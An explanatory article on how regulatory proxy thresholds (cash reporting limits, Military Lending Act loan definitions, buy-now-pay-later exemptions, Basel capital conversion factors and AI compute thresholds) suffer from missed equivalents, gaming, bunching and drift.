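# Proxy thresholds for high-risk categories in financial and technology regulation

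## What a proxy threshold is and how it can fail

A proxy threshold is a legal cutoff on a measurable quantity or feature that stands in for a risk the regulator cannot observe directly. Financial regulators set such thresholds on the length of a loan or the total assets of a bank. Export-control officials set them on the speed of a chip, and several recent AI laws set them on the amount of computation used to train a model. A product or firm that crosses the threshold falls into a high-risk category and is subject to extra duties, such as filing reports, holding more capital or applying for a licence.

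A proxy threshold uses a quantity that stands in for a danger that is harder to measure. Lawmakers who single out large banks worry about the damage that a failure would do to everyone else. Because a balance sheet doesn't show that damage, they use total assets, which are easy to look up. The rule works only as long as the quantity is a reliable guide to the danger.

### Why regulators settle for a number

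To judge directly how risky a product is, a regulator needs specialists, time and information the firm may not want to share, and two competent examiners may still disagree. A numerical threshold is easy to check. A firm can work out in advance which side of it the product falls on, and there is little to dispute if the case reaches court.

Legal scholars discuss this choice as one between rules and standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a safe speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges what somebody did. Whoever writes a rule has to work out the right conduct in advance, but only once. Under a standard,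 every driver, adviser and judge has to work it out again. Rules therefore suit conduct that recurs in much the same form millions of times, such as bank deposits, and standards suit rare or varied conduct, where studying every possibility in advance would waste effort.

A rule gets some cases wrong. The speed limit of 100 penalises a careful driver on an empty road and misses a reckless one doing 95 in fog. Kaplow called these errors over- and underinclusiveness, and he distinguished the timing of a law from its level of detail. Drafters can make a rule as detailed as they like, with lower limits for rain, for lorries and for new drivers. Each condition brings the rule closer to the risk, but people then need more information to follow it and officials need more to enforce it. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) focuses on these information burdens. A threshold on one number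 requires little information but matches the risk only roughly.

### Missed equivalents, gaming and drift

A missed equivalent is a product, firm or model that carries the same risk as those in the category but falls outside its definition. It can exist without anyone trying to evade the rule. Suppose a legislature writes a rule for loans of up to 30 days because short loans have trapped borrowers. Lenders may already have been selling 60-day loans at the same price to the same kind of customer.

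Gaming means changing the measured feature to stay outside a category without a matching reduction in risk. For example, if a rule covers loans of up to 30 days, a lender could game it by extending a 30-day loan to 31 days and changing nothing else. Gaming leads to missed equivalents, which are products with similar risk that fall outside the category, because a product that one firm designed to avoid the definition can become an ordinary product that other firms copy.

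Drift is a change over time in what a fixed threshold catches. Inflation, technical progress and firms' own adaptation cause it. A threshold can catch more computers as ordinary ones reach speeds that only the fastest machines once had, or fewer firms as some learn to carry out the dangerous activity with less of the measured quantity and fall below the threshold.

Goodhart's law describes the mechanism behind gaming, though it was originally about monetary policy. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in "Problems of Monetary Management", a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. Central banks had observed fairly stable relationships between the money stock and the rest of the economy, and had begun to set policy using targets for the money stock. The relationships then broke down. Goodhart generalised,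 half-jokingly, that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The oil shock and the property boom of those years would have disturbed the figures anyway, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had picked as targets.

The energy writer Ed Crooks notes that people have since applied the idea to healthcare, financial regulation and energy efficiency standards. It also applies quite directly to thresholds. A regulator may study past loans and find that the short ones did the most harm. The lenders in that data had no reason to care whether a loan counted as short, but a new rule based on loan length gives them one. The idea does not explain every failure, though. Inflation can shift a threshold even if nobody reacts to it, and an equivalent product that the threshold misses may have existed before the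 rule.

### Bunching below the line

Bunching is an unusual concentration of firms or products close to a threshold, on its lightly regulated side. A small model shows why firms bunch and how wide a range of them do so.

A firm's natural size, s, is the size it would choose if there were no rule. The regulator sets a threshold, T, and every firm larger than T pays a fixed compliance cost, C. A firm whose natural size is above T can either stay at s and pay C, or shrink to T and avoid C. It has no reason to shrink below T, because that would cost more and save nothing further.

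Shrinking costs the firm profit, since s was its best size. Take that loss to be ½k(s − T)². The square reflects the fact that a small step away from the best size costs very little and each further step costs more than the one before. The constant k sets how quickly the loss mounts. The firm shrinks if the loss is smaller than the compliance cost:

½k(s − T)² < C

Multiplying both sides by 2/k gives (s − T)² < 2C/k, and taking the square root gives s < T + √(2C/k). Every firm with a natural size between T and T + √(2C/k) therefore ends up at exactly T.

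Suppose T = 100, C = 2 and k = 0.04. Then √(2C/k) = 10, so every firm whose natural size is between 100 and 110 chooses a size of 100. A firm of natural size 105 gives up 0.5 in profit to save 2. A firm of natural size 112 would have to give up 2.88, so it stays at 112 and complies. If there would naturally be ten firms per unit of size in that range, a chart of firm sizes would show a hundred extra firms at 100 and none from there up to 110. The pattern is less sharp in real data because firms differ in k and cannot control their size exactly, but economists have measured it among banks near asset thresholds.

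The width of the affected range depends on the square root of C/k, so quadrupling the compliance cost to 8 doubles the range to 20. k is lower when a firm can change the measured number without changing its business. If k falls by a factor of 100, to 0.0004, while the compliance cost stays at its original level, every firm from 100 to 200 gathers at the threshold. A threshold on something firms can relabel or reschedule is therefore much more exposed to avoidance than one on something they would have to sell or shut down.

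Bunching does not by itself prove gaming. A firm that really shrinks from 108 to 100 also sheds some of whatever risk comes with size, which may be what the regulator wanted. To call it gaming, one has to know that the number fell but the risk did not.

### The $10,000 cash report

One American rule has failed in all three ways. US banks, casinos and money services businesses (firms that cash cheques, change currency or transmit money) must report any customer's cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that collects them for criminal investigators. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the duty in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). The Bank Secrecy Act originally set a standard with no figure, requiring only that the reports be highly useful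 to law enforcement. The Treasury turned that standard into a rule in 1972 by setting the $10,000 threshold.

Gaming this threshold takes almost no effort. Someone with $18,000 in cash can make two deposits of $9,000, so in the terms of the bunching model k is close to zero. In October 1986 Congress made such splitting, known as structuring, a crime in its own right. Under the U.S. Code's section *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a person who splits transactions to evade the report faces up to five years in prison. The maximum is ten years if the person is also breaking another federal law, or if the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The offence depends on the purpose of the splitting, and the money may be lawful.

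In 1987 the Treasury added a rule for combining transactions. The current text, *Aggregation* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that they total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. The bank does not have to add together deposits made on different days. To catch those, the government relies on a separate duty to report suspicious activity. That duty is much closer to a standard, because the bank has to judge what looks like evasion.

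Neither measure ended structuring. GAO found that financial institutions reported more than 900,000 structuring activities in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. That figure is not a count of launderers, because bank staff told GAO that some customers split deposits simply to avoid giving personal details. Many police and federal officials see these reports as a benefit of the threshold, because they say it forces criminals into odd behaviour that exposes them.

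The $10,000 threshold drifted because it was never indexed to inflation. GAO put its equivalent in 2023 dollars at about $72,880, so the threshold has fallen by about 86% in real terms without anyone voting to lower it. Filings rose from 12.9 million in fiscal 2002 to 20.9 million in fiscal 2023, though GAO noted that automated detection also increased filings and the move from cash to cards reduced them. An indexed threshold would have removed at least 90% of the reports in every year since 2014, and a $20,000 threshold would have removed 65% of those filed in 2023.

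The value of those extra reports is disputed. Law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023 through FinCEN's portal, and the dollar amount was only weakly related to which ones they opened. In 2023 they opened about 3.4% of the reports for amounts above $50,000 and 2.2% of those below. These figures are a rough measure of use, because an investigator can read part of a report in search results without opening it. An estimated 76% of agencies told GAO that a higher threshold would hurt their work. Officials at Homeland Security Investigations had a concern specific to this rule. They feared that changing the threshold would make it harder to prove a suspect had known about it. But 64% of agencies said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead with similar efficiency, which suggests that the threshold is less useful than its defenders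 claim.

Congress tried to make the rule more precise by ordering exemptions in 1994. Banks may now exempt some ordinary businesses, provided no more than half of a business's revenue comes from a list of excluded activities. Large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely use the exemption, because establishing that a customer qualifies costs more, and carries more legal risk, than filing the report. So banks keep filing reports on grocers, restaurants and petrol stations, which investigators open less often than the average report. This illustrates Kaplow's trade-off, since the extra condition matched the rule more closely to the risk but made the exemption too expensive to use.

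The duty misses equivalent transactions because it covers only cash, and criminals also move money in other ways. A bank transfer of $50,000 triggers no currency report, though other record-keeping rules apply to it. Orrick's *Treasury releases 2026 national risk assessments* (2026) reports that the Treasury found criminals moving money through digital assets as well as through banks and money services businesses. In December 2020, FinCEN proposed extending the $10,000 report to cryptocurrency moving to or from "unhosted" wallets, which individuals control without an intermediary. Institutions would have had to identify people on the other side of a transaction who were not their customers. FinCEN withdrew the proposal on 5 October 2026, citing the administration's deregulatory agenda, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* (2026).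 Suspicious activity reporting still applies to such transfers.

The Treasury has kept a lower cash-reporting threshold for some businesses while considering higher ones for banks. In September 2026 it renewed an order that makes money services businesses in listed areas of Texas and New Mexico report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). FinCEN is also inviting reports of customers who split payments to stay below that threshold. In the same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel that the administration was moving towards looser reporting rules for banks, as Hill (2026) reported in *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*. The options include higher thresholds and some allowance for another proxy, the length of time a bank has known its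 customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

### From cash to computation

In 2023 Toner and Fist, two policy researchers summarizing workshops on the regulation of advanced AI, cited the $10,000 report as a warning. They saw why lawmakers might want a threshold on training computation, which is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and which closely tracks capability among models of a given type. But they expected strict duties above the threshold to push developers into creative accounting, much as depositors split their cash. They also doubted that the measure could work alone for long, since new methods might use computation differently or need less of it. (They described the American duty as covering all transactions, but it covers only cash.) How well the analogy holds depends again on k. Splitting a deposit takes a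 second trip to the bank, while how hard it is to lower a reported computing total depends on what the law counts.

The unit in such laws is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Training compute is the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers on data until its outputs improve. A thousand chips running at 10^15 FLOP per second for 100 days would perform about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Real chips do not sustain their top speed, so an actual run would take longer. A threshold on training compute alone excludes inference compute, which is the computation the trained model uses each time it answers a question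 or carries out a task.

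## Payday loans and instalment credit defined by term, amount and number of payments

A payday loan is a small cash advance that the borrower promises to repay on the next payday. The lender takes a post-dated cheque or access to the borrower's bank account as security. The fee looks modest for a two-week loan but equals an annual rate of several hundred percent, and a borrower who cannot repay often rolls the loan over and pays the fee again. Near American military bases in 2006, payday lenders charged annual rates of 390 to 780 percent, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on the Military Lending Act* (2021). They targeted young service members, who had a reliable income but little experience with money.

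In October 2006 Congress passed the Military Lending Act, which caps the cost of credit to active-duty service members and their dependants at 36 percent a year. Interest, most fees and credit insurance premiums count towards the cap. Similar caps date from 1914 to 1943, when 34 states passed small-loan laws that generally limited interest to 3 to 3.5 percent a month. Congress excluded mortgages and car finance from the act, but otherwise left the Defense Department to decide which loans the cap would cover.

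### The 2007 definitions

The Department had less than a year to write its rule, and it worried that a broad one would cut service members off from harmless credit. It therefore covered only the three products it thought most dangerous. A payday loan counted if it was closed-end, ran for 91 days or fewer and was for no more than $2,000. (Closed-end credit is a single advance over a fixed term, unlike a credit card, which the borrower can draw on repeatedly.) A vehicle title loan, which is secured by a car the borrower already owns, counted if it was closed-end and ran for 181 days or fewer. The Department also covered closed-end loans of any length or size that the borrower agreed to repay from a tax refund.

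The payday definition covered only loans that met all of its conditions, so a lender could avoid the cap by offering a loan that failed just one. Each condition that narrowed the rule towards the riskiest loans therefore also gave lenders another way to avoid the cap. In the bunching model, the relevant k is that of the feature that costs the lender least to change. The Department of Defense acknowledges this weakness in a footnote to *Limitations on Terms of Consumer Credit Extended to Service Members and Dependents* (2015). A lender could legally avoid the cap by making a payday loan open-end, extending it past 91 days or raising it above $2,000.

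The rule worked quite well for the loans it defined. Fox (2012), in *The Military Lending Act Five Years Later*, a report for the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, found 70 percent fewer payday outlets near Camp Pendleton in California after the act took effect. The military's relief societies saw far fewer clients in trouble over payday or title loans. Banks stopped making tax refund loans to service members. A lender cannot easily disguise a refund loan, because it is defined by repayment from the refund. The comparison with refund loans is limited, though, because bank regulators ended refund loans by banks for everybody in 2012.

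### Equally costly loans outside the definitions

In December 2014 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB 2014) described several loans that the cap did not cover. An Illinois lender made a title loan to a service member's spouse at 300 percent a year. Its 12-month term was too long for the title-loan definition, which stopped at 181 days. A California company lent a service member $2,600 at 219 percent. The amount was $600 over the payday-loan limit, and the one-year term alone would also have put the loan outside the definition. An offshore internet lender charged a service member in Delaware 584 percent on an open-end line of credit, which the definitions did not cover at any length or size.

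The spouse in the Illinois case borrowed $2,575 and, by the CFPB's figures, paid $5,720.24 for the credit. Those numbers fit twelve equal monthly payments of about $691. At 300 percent a year, the interest is 25 percent a month, so the first month's interest was about $644 and the first payment reduced the debt by only about $47. After six payments, the spouse would have paid nearly $4,150 and still owed about $2,040. The same loan at 36 percent would have required payments of about $259 a month and cost about $529 in interest over the year. The longer term took the loan outside the cap and increased the total interest.

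Some equivalent loans were outside the definitions from the start, without lenders having to change them. Fox pointed out that Colorado law set a minimum term of six months for payday loans, so loans that complied with state law exceeded the federal 91-day limit. The Department had also left out the instalment loans that some companies marketed specifically to the military, although its own 2006 report had described them as a problem. Fox found that other lenders did change their products, some by setting terms slightly longer than the definitions covered and others by relabelling payday and title loans as open-end credit.

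It is much less clear how common this was. The CFPB had individual contracts and account data on one product, the deposit advance, in which a bank lends against a customer's next pay deposit. Over 12 months, 22 percent of service members' accounts had at least one advance, against 16 percent in a comparison group that also included service members. Service members in the sample borrowed more than $50 million, or about $5 million in fees at the typical rate of $10 per $100. Annual rates typically exceeded 300 percent. The cap did not apply to many of these advances because banks had structured them as open-end credit.

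That is good evidence of expensive lending outside the rule, but it does not show that lending moved there because of the rule. Showing that would take figures for the same market before and after 2007. Chanin, Poindexter and Rogers (2015) emphasised this gap in *CFPB Weighs in on Department of Defense Military Lending Act Proposed Rule*, a law firm alert that Mondaq republished in full. They objected that the report relied on five anecdotes and on deposit-advance data from a 2013 paper. Their criticism of the data is fair, although an L. Chanin, apparently the same lawyer, had filed comments against the wider rule for a group of credit card issuers. A military survey reported in the Department of Defense's *Enhancement of Protections on Consumer Credit for Members of the Armed Forces* (2014) found that 11 percent of enlisted members had used payday loans, title loans, deposit advances, pawnshops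 or instalment loans above 36 percent, but it did not trace any movement from covered loans to uncovered ones.

The Department could conclude that its definitions were badly drawn without measuring a shift in lending, because the ways around them were clear from the text. Its 2014 report to Congress proposed to stop defining problem loans one by one and to cover consumer credit generally.

### The objection about access to credit

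Lenders replied that a wider definition would hurt the people it was supposed to help. Checking an application and setting up a loan costs about as much for $300 as for $3,000, so a cap on the annual rate can make small loans unprofitable. One credit union told the Department of Defense that over 40 percent of its military members lived on less than $30,000 a year, and that most of them could not qualify for an ordinary loan or credit card. If lenders withdrew, borrowers could struggle to pay for an emergency such as a car repair.

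The Department called this a false choice between access and protection. Navy Federal Credit Union supported covering more products, and consumer groups listed dozens of institutions whose loans already met the cap. A trade association of payday lenders also endorsed broader coverage, presumably because its members were already subject to the cap and their competitors were not. Even the banking associations that opposed the proposal suggested dropping the limits on term and amount and covering open-end credit, provided that insured banks were exempt. The Department refused that exemption because it reasoned that bank supervisors look mainly at whether a bank is sound, which does little to hold down what a service member pays for a loan.

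By 2015 few people defended the 91-day and $2,000 limits. The dispute was about how much useful credit a rate cap would remove once lenders could no longer avoid it.

### The Truth in Lending test

In July 2015 the Department replaced its product definitions with a test from the Truth in Lending Act, the general federal law on credit disclosure. With exceptions, mainly for mortgages and for loans to buy a car or other goods that secure the loan, the cap now covers personal credit that meets either of two conditions:

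- the credit carries a finance charge, which broadly means that the borrower pays for it;
- a written agreement makes it payable in more than four instalments.

Lenders had to comply by October 2016, and credit card issuers by October 2017.

The finance-charge condition is a functional definition, meaning it depends on what a product does rather than on a number or form its seller can easily change. All the loans in the CFPB's examples meet it. A lender that stretches the term, raises the amount or calls the loan a credit line is still charging the borrower for credit. It can avoid the condition only by ending that charge, which removes the danger that a rate cap addresses.

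The four-instalment condition is a numerical proxy for interest hidden in the price of goods. Without it, a seller could advertise free credit and add the interest to the price. In *Mourning v. Family Publications Service* (1973), a case about magazine subscriptions sold on instalments, the Supreme Court upheld the rule as a reasonable way to stop sellers hiding the cost of credit.

A broad definition would achieve little if lenders could relabel interest as charges the cap did not count. Banks and credit unions asked the Department of Defense to leave application and participation fees out of the calculation. On a one-month loan of $200, a lender may charge $6 at 36 percent a year. If a $20 application fee did not count, the lender could collect $26, a rate of about 156 percent, and still report 36 percent. The Department compared lenders who divide their revenue between fees and interest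 to a saver who sorts cash into envelopes, since the borrower pays the same total either way. One credit union had explained that the annual fee on its small loans offset losses from a default rate of nearly 10 percent, which lenders normally cover with interest.

The Department made two narrow exceptions. Card issuers may leave out fees that are genuine and reasonable for their type. Federal credit unions and insured banks may leave out one application fee in any 12 months on certain short, small loans. Credit unions had a practical case for the second exception, because their regulator allowed an application fee of up to $20 on its approved alternative to payday loans. On the $200 loan above, a $20 fee alone is more than three times the month's permitted charge.

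### What happened to service members

Researchers disagree about whether payday loans harm service members. *In Harm's Way*, by Carrell and Zinman, compared airmen posted to bases in states with different lending laws. Where airmen could get payday loans, average job performance and retention fell, and severely poor readiness became more common. Carter and Skimmyhorn (2017), in *Much Ado about Nothing?*, applied a similar approach to US Army soldiers and also compared outcomes before and after the 2007 rule. They found few adverse effects with any method. If they are right, even a definition with no gaps would help service members only modestly.

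The original act seems to have moved some borrowers towards cheaper credit. In the Boston Fed's *The Military Lending Act*, Roman Galperin reports a study that compared service members in states that had already banned payday-type loans with those in states where the act removed them. Credit scores did not change on average, but total credit card limits rose by about 13 percent. Borrowers who had lost access to the loans applied for more credit when they had less than $300 left, which is a bad time to apply. Their periods of very tight credit had lasted over nine months on average and became about two weeks shorter. The study covered only people with mainstream credit records, but about 40 percent of people who use payday-type loans have no mainstream credit products.

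The main evidence on the 2015 expansion is an Urban Institute study, summarised in Consumer Finance Monitor's *New study finds Military Lending Act expansion had limited impact* (2023). The researchers used data from 2013 to 2021 to compare people with poor credit scores in military communities, defined as postcodes where more than half of employed people were on active duty, with similar people elsewhere. They found no effect on late payment, collections or credit scores. Among people with the very lowest scores, those in military communities became 7 percentage points less likely to have a credit card, and their limits were $1,422 lower.

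This gives the access objection some support, but the study is a weak test of the new definition. It covers revolving credit, mostly cards, and cards seldom cost as much as 36 percent. It did not measure loans like the 300 percent title loan, which the new definition was meant to catch. Lenders of that kind generally do not report to the main credit bureaus, which the Boston Fed noted is true of the whole market.

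The other sources don't settle the matter either. Carpenter, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *Do payday lending bans protect or constrain regional economies?*, found mixed effects on the economies of counties with military bases, apart from a consistent fall in the number of firms opening and closing. The Department of Defense said in 2021 that the act was working as intended, citing surveys and fewer requests for help with high-cost debt. The Online Lenders Alliance, a trade group, objected that the Department had given no figures for the volume of loans to service members. Without those figures, nobody can say how much of the lending once outside the cap became cheaper and how much disappeared. Even so, a Senate bill introduced in February 2026 would extend the act's protections to all consumers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Short-Term, Small-Dollar Lending*.

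### Four payments and no interest

The Truth in Lending test leaves a gap for credit with no finance charge and no more than four instalments. In a typical "buy now, pay later" loan, a shopper buys something for $200, pays $50 at the checkout and pays the other $150 in three fortnightly instalments. The lender pays the shop at once, minus a commission. Because the loan has no finance charge and only three instalments, it is outside the Military Lending Act and most of Truth in Lending.

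The lender still earns money on the credit. If the commission is 4 percent, it receives $8. The shopper owes $150 for two weeks, $100 for the next two and $50 for the last two, an average of $100 over six weeks, so the $8 is a return of about 69 percent a year. The commission is not a finance charge, because the shop charges the same price to customers who pay cash. If shops raise their prices to cover the commission, all their customers share the cost, much as they might with credit card fees. This resembles the interest hidden in prices that the four-instalment rule was written to expose, but the rule does not apply to credit repaid in four payments.

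Lenders settled on four payments, the most the test allows. This looks like bunching, though it may not have started as an attempt to avoid the rule. Afterpay, one of the best-known lenders, offered plans with four fortnightly payments in Australia before it entered the American market in 2018. American lenders still had a good legal reason to stay at four.

In May 2024 the CFPB tried to close part of the gap with an interpretive rule, a statement of how it reads existing law. Truth in Lending imposes some duties on anyone who issues a credit card, even if the credit is free and payable in four instalments or fewer. The bureau argued that the online account through which a shopper takes out these loans works like a card. Lenders would have had to investigate disputes, credit borrowers for returned goods and send billing statements. The rule would not have made them check whether a borrower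 could afford the loan. A financial technology trade group sued in October 2024, arguing among other things that the bureau was imposing new duties without following the required procedure. Under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew the rule in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

There is a reasonable case that these loans are less risky than payday loans, and not just another form of them. The borrower pays no interest, so a 36 percent cap would have nothing to limit, and the debt normally ends after six weeks. Lenders commonly block new purchases after a missed payment, so the debt does not roll over and grow like a payday loan. Late fees can be high relative to a small purchase, but they are not lenders' main source of income, and borrowers who pay on time avoid them.

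The more plausible danger is that people borrow too much through many small loans. A January 2025 CFPB study matched loans from six large lenders to credit records. About 63 percent of borrowers had several loans at once at some point in the year, and a third borrowed from more than one lender. Nearly two-thirds of the loans went to people with low credit scores. Yet borrowers defaulted on only about 2 percent of the loans, compared with about 10 percent on credit cards.

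That default rate is low partly because lenders usually take payments automatically from a debit card, so a borrower who runs short may pay this lender and fall behind elsewhere. deHaan, Kim, Lourie and Zhu found signs of this in *Buy Now Pay (Pain?) Later* (2024), where new users' overdraft charges and credit card interest and fees rose quickly compared with those of non-users. But people may turn to these loans just as their finances worsen, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise the loans cause. On this evidence, four-payment credit is a missed equivalent for the risk of overborrowing but not for the risk of extreme interest.

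### The British exemption

British law had a wider exemption, which covered interest-free credit for goods and services if the customer repaid in no more than 12 instalments within 12 months. The American test would cover an interest-free loan with ten monthly payments, because it has more than four instalments, but British law exempted it. The exemption suits a dentist who spreads a bill or a club that collects its annual fee monthly, but it also let finance companies offer the same terms on the checkout pages of thousands of shops.

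Lending of this kind grew from £0.06 billion in 2017 to over £13 billion in 2024, while the limits of 12 instalments and 12 months stayed the same. This is an example of drift through firms' adaptation, because the growth turned an allowance for routine payment plans into the legal basis of a large consumer credit market. It does not show that every loan did harm, or that the exemption alone caused the growth, since online shopping was also expanding. The Woolard Review, which the financial regulator had commissioned, called for urgent regulation in February 2021, but regulation took more than five years to arrive.

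Buy now, pay later loans from third-party lenders have been regulated credit since 15 July 2026, according to *Regulating Buy Now Pay Later (BNPL)* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). These lenders must hold FCA authorisation or a temporary permission, check that customers can afford to repay, give them clear information and support those in difficulty. Fully authorised firms must also send the FCA data on their lending, which should make the harm easier to measure than it has been in the United States. Agreements signed before that date remain exempt, as does some other credit, such as credit for insurance premiums and loans to employees.

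The new boundary depends mainly on who lends. Credit is regulated if the lender and the supplier of the goods are different persons, so a shop that offers interest-free instalments itself can still use the old exemption. According to the FCA, an agreement is also regulated if the lender becomes the legal supplier through an arrangement with a merchant, so a finance company cannot avoid regulation by buying the goods from the shop and reselling them to the customer.

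A retailer with enough capital can more simply do the lending itself. Its customer could owe the same amount on the same dates as a regulated lender's customer, without the same affordability check. Building a credit business would cost a small shop far more than it saved, but the cost could be modest for a large chain that already runs its own payment accounts. The rules are only a few months old, so it is too early to know whether large retailers will do this.

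## Bank capital rules based on maturity and credit ratings

Bank regulators used a time limit like the 91-day limit on payday loans, but on a much larger scale. Their one-year limit helped determine how much capital the world's biggest banks had to hold. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and retained profits. The bank never has to repay it, so it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. To make banks hold more capital against riskier assets, regulators multiply each exposure by a risk weight and require capital equal to a fixed percentage of the result. With a risk weight of 100 percent and a requirement of 8 percent, a bank that lends a company $100 needs $8 of capital.

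These figures come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), an agreement among supervisors from twelve countries, usually called Basel I. Basel I had five risk weights, from 0 to 100 percent. Loans to private companies carried a weight of 100 percent, whatever the company's finances. Home mortgages carried 50 percent, so a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 it lent.

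### The 364-day credit line

A bank also takes a risk when it promises to lend later. A company may pay for the right to borrow up to $100 million whenever it likes, and it is most likely to use that right when other lenders have turned it down. Basel I therefore converted an undrawn commitment into an equivalent amount of lending before applying the risk weight. The conversion factor was 50 percent for a commitment of more than one year and zero for a shorter one. The Committee described longer maturity as "serving broadly as a proxy for higher risk facilities". For each $100 of a longer commitment to a company, the bank needed:

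$100 × 50% × 100% × 8% = $4

Suppose a company wants to be able to borrow $100 million at any time over the next five years. Before the company borrows anything, the bank needs $4 million of capital if it signs a five-year commitment, but none if it signs a 364-day commitment and renews it every year. If shareholders expect a return 5 percentage points a year higher than lenders do, the $4 million costs the bank an extra $200,000 a year. Renewal takes only a little paperwork, so k in the bunching model is close to zero. As expected, the 364-day line became a standard product in corporate lending.

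The 364-day line is slightly less risky because the bank can refuse to renew it for a customer in trouble, whereas a five-year commitment binds the bank unless the customer breaks the terms. But the customer can draw the whole $100 million before the shorter line expires, and a company that sees trouble coming has a strong reason to do so. The difference in risk hardly justified requiring $4 million of capital for the five-year line and none for the 364-day line.

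### Asset-backed commercial paper

Banks used the one-year limit on a much larger scale in the market for asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt backed by a pool of assets such as mortgages. A bank would set up a conduit, a separate legal entity whose only business was to buy and hold these assets. The conduit typically bought assets maturing in three to five years, paid for them by selling paper due within 30 days, and repaid old paper by selling new paper. The buyers, mostly money market funds, accepted a low interest rate because the bank promised to repay them if the conduit could not.

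The capital requirement depended on how the bank worded its promise to repay investors. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to repay them whatever happened to the assets, so regulators required as much capital as for a loan. Under a liquidity guarantee, it had to repay them only if the assets were not in default. Regulators regarded a liquidity guarantee as cover for a temporary shortage of cash and required no capital for one lasting a year or less.

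*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) explains that, in practice, investors got much the same protection from either promise. Contracts usually defined default by a slow-moving indicator, such as a credit rating falling below investment grade or late payments rising past a set level. The median maturity of outstanding paper was only 28 days, so investors who heard bad news could stop buying new paper and collect from the bank before the assets counted as in default.

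The market grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, when it was larger than the market for US Treasury bills. Acharya and colleagues used reports from the rating agency Moody's to sort conduits by type of guarantee. Some guarantees were weaker than the two described above. Extendible notes let the conduit postpone repayment, usually by up to 60 days, which gave the assets more time to default before repayment. Structured investment vehicles also sold longer-term debt that the bank did not guarantee.

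| Guarantee | Share of paper, January 2007 | Share of paper that defaulted by December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity | 61% | 0% |
| Credit | 13% | 0% |
| Extendible notes | 19% | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle | 7% | 16.6% |

Banks may have favored liquidity guarantees for reasons other than avoiding capital requirements, so the researchers tested this motive using data on 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. A bank that games its regulatory capital ratio will appear to have plenty of capital, so they also used the ratio of equity to total assets, without risk weights. When this ratio was one standard deviation lower, a bank's liquidity-guaranteed paper was larger by about 10 percent of its equity, or two-fifths of the average exposure. They found no such relationship for credit guarantees, which gave investors similar protection but saved the bank no capital.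 Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduit assets, and their banks sponsored no conduits. This fits the same explanation, though it is evidence from only two countries.

The profits also suggest that conduits made money only because they needed so little capital. With a requirement of 8 percent and the same 5-point premium for shareholders' money, holding full capital would have cost 0.4 percent of the assets a year. The few banks that published figures earned about 0.1 percent.

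On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight paper jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the federal funds rate. By December the amount of paper outstanding fell to $833 billion. Investors who held paper at the start of the run still recovered nearly all their money. Only 2.5 percent of the paper defaulted, and none of the defaulted paper had a liquidity guarantee.

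The banks bore most of the losses. Nobody had published loss rates for conduit assets as a whole, so Acharya and colleagues assumed rates of 5 to 15 percent. This gave losses of $68 billion to $204 billion for the sponsoring banks and about $2 billion to $5 billion for investors. The totals are rough, but the split between banks and investors depends much less on the assumed rate. Citigroup sponsored $93 billion of commercial paper, slightly more than its core regulatory capital.

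### Repairs to the conversion factor

In the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), four American federal agencies had already accepted that a bank faces credit risk on a conduit guarantee regardless of its term. They first proposed a conversion factor of 20 percent for guarantees of a year or less. Seven commenters called this too high, citing low past losses, and six of them suggested 5 to 10 percent. The agencies settled on 10 percent, which required 80 cents of capital per $100 guaranteed instead of $8. Low past losses were weak evidence of low risk, because the market had never been through a run like the one in 2007.

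Liquidity-guaranteed paper from commercial banks then grew from about $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007, despite the higher capital requirement. Banks had feared a larger increase. After the collapse of Enron, which had hidden debt in similar vehicles, accounting rule-makers moved to put conduits on their sponsors' balance sheets, which could have subjected banks to the full $8. The 2004 rule removed that threat by permanently letting banks leave conduit assets out when they calculated risk-weighted capital, and it added only a small charge.

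The agencies did not extend this exemption to the leverage ratio, a simpler test that compares capital with total assets. Banks also avoided this requirement by using accounting rules that let them keep a conduit off their balance sheets if someone else bore its expected loss. Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the loss if default happens, and it was tiny for highly rated assets. Banks sold outside investors notes that covered the expected loss, worth about 0.1 percent of the assets by one industry estimate, and kept the risk of a large loss themselves.

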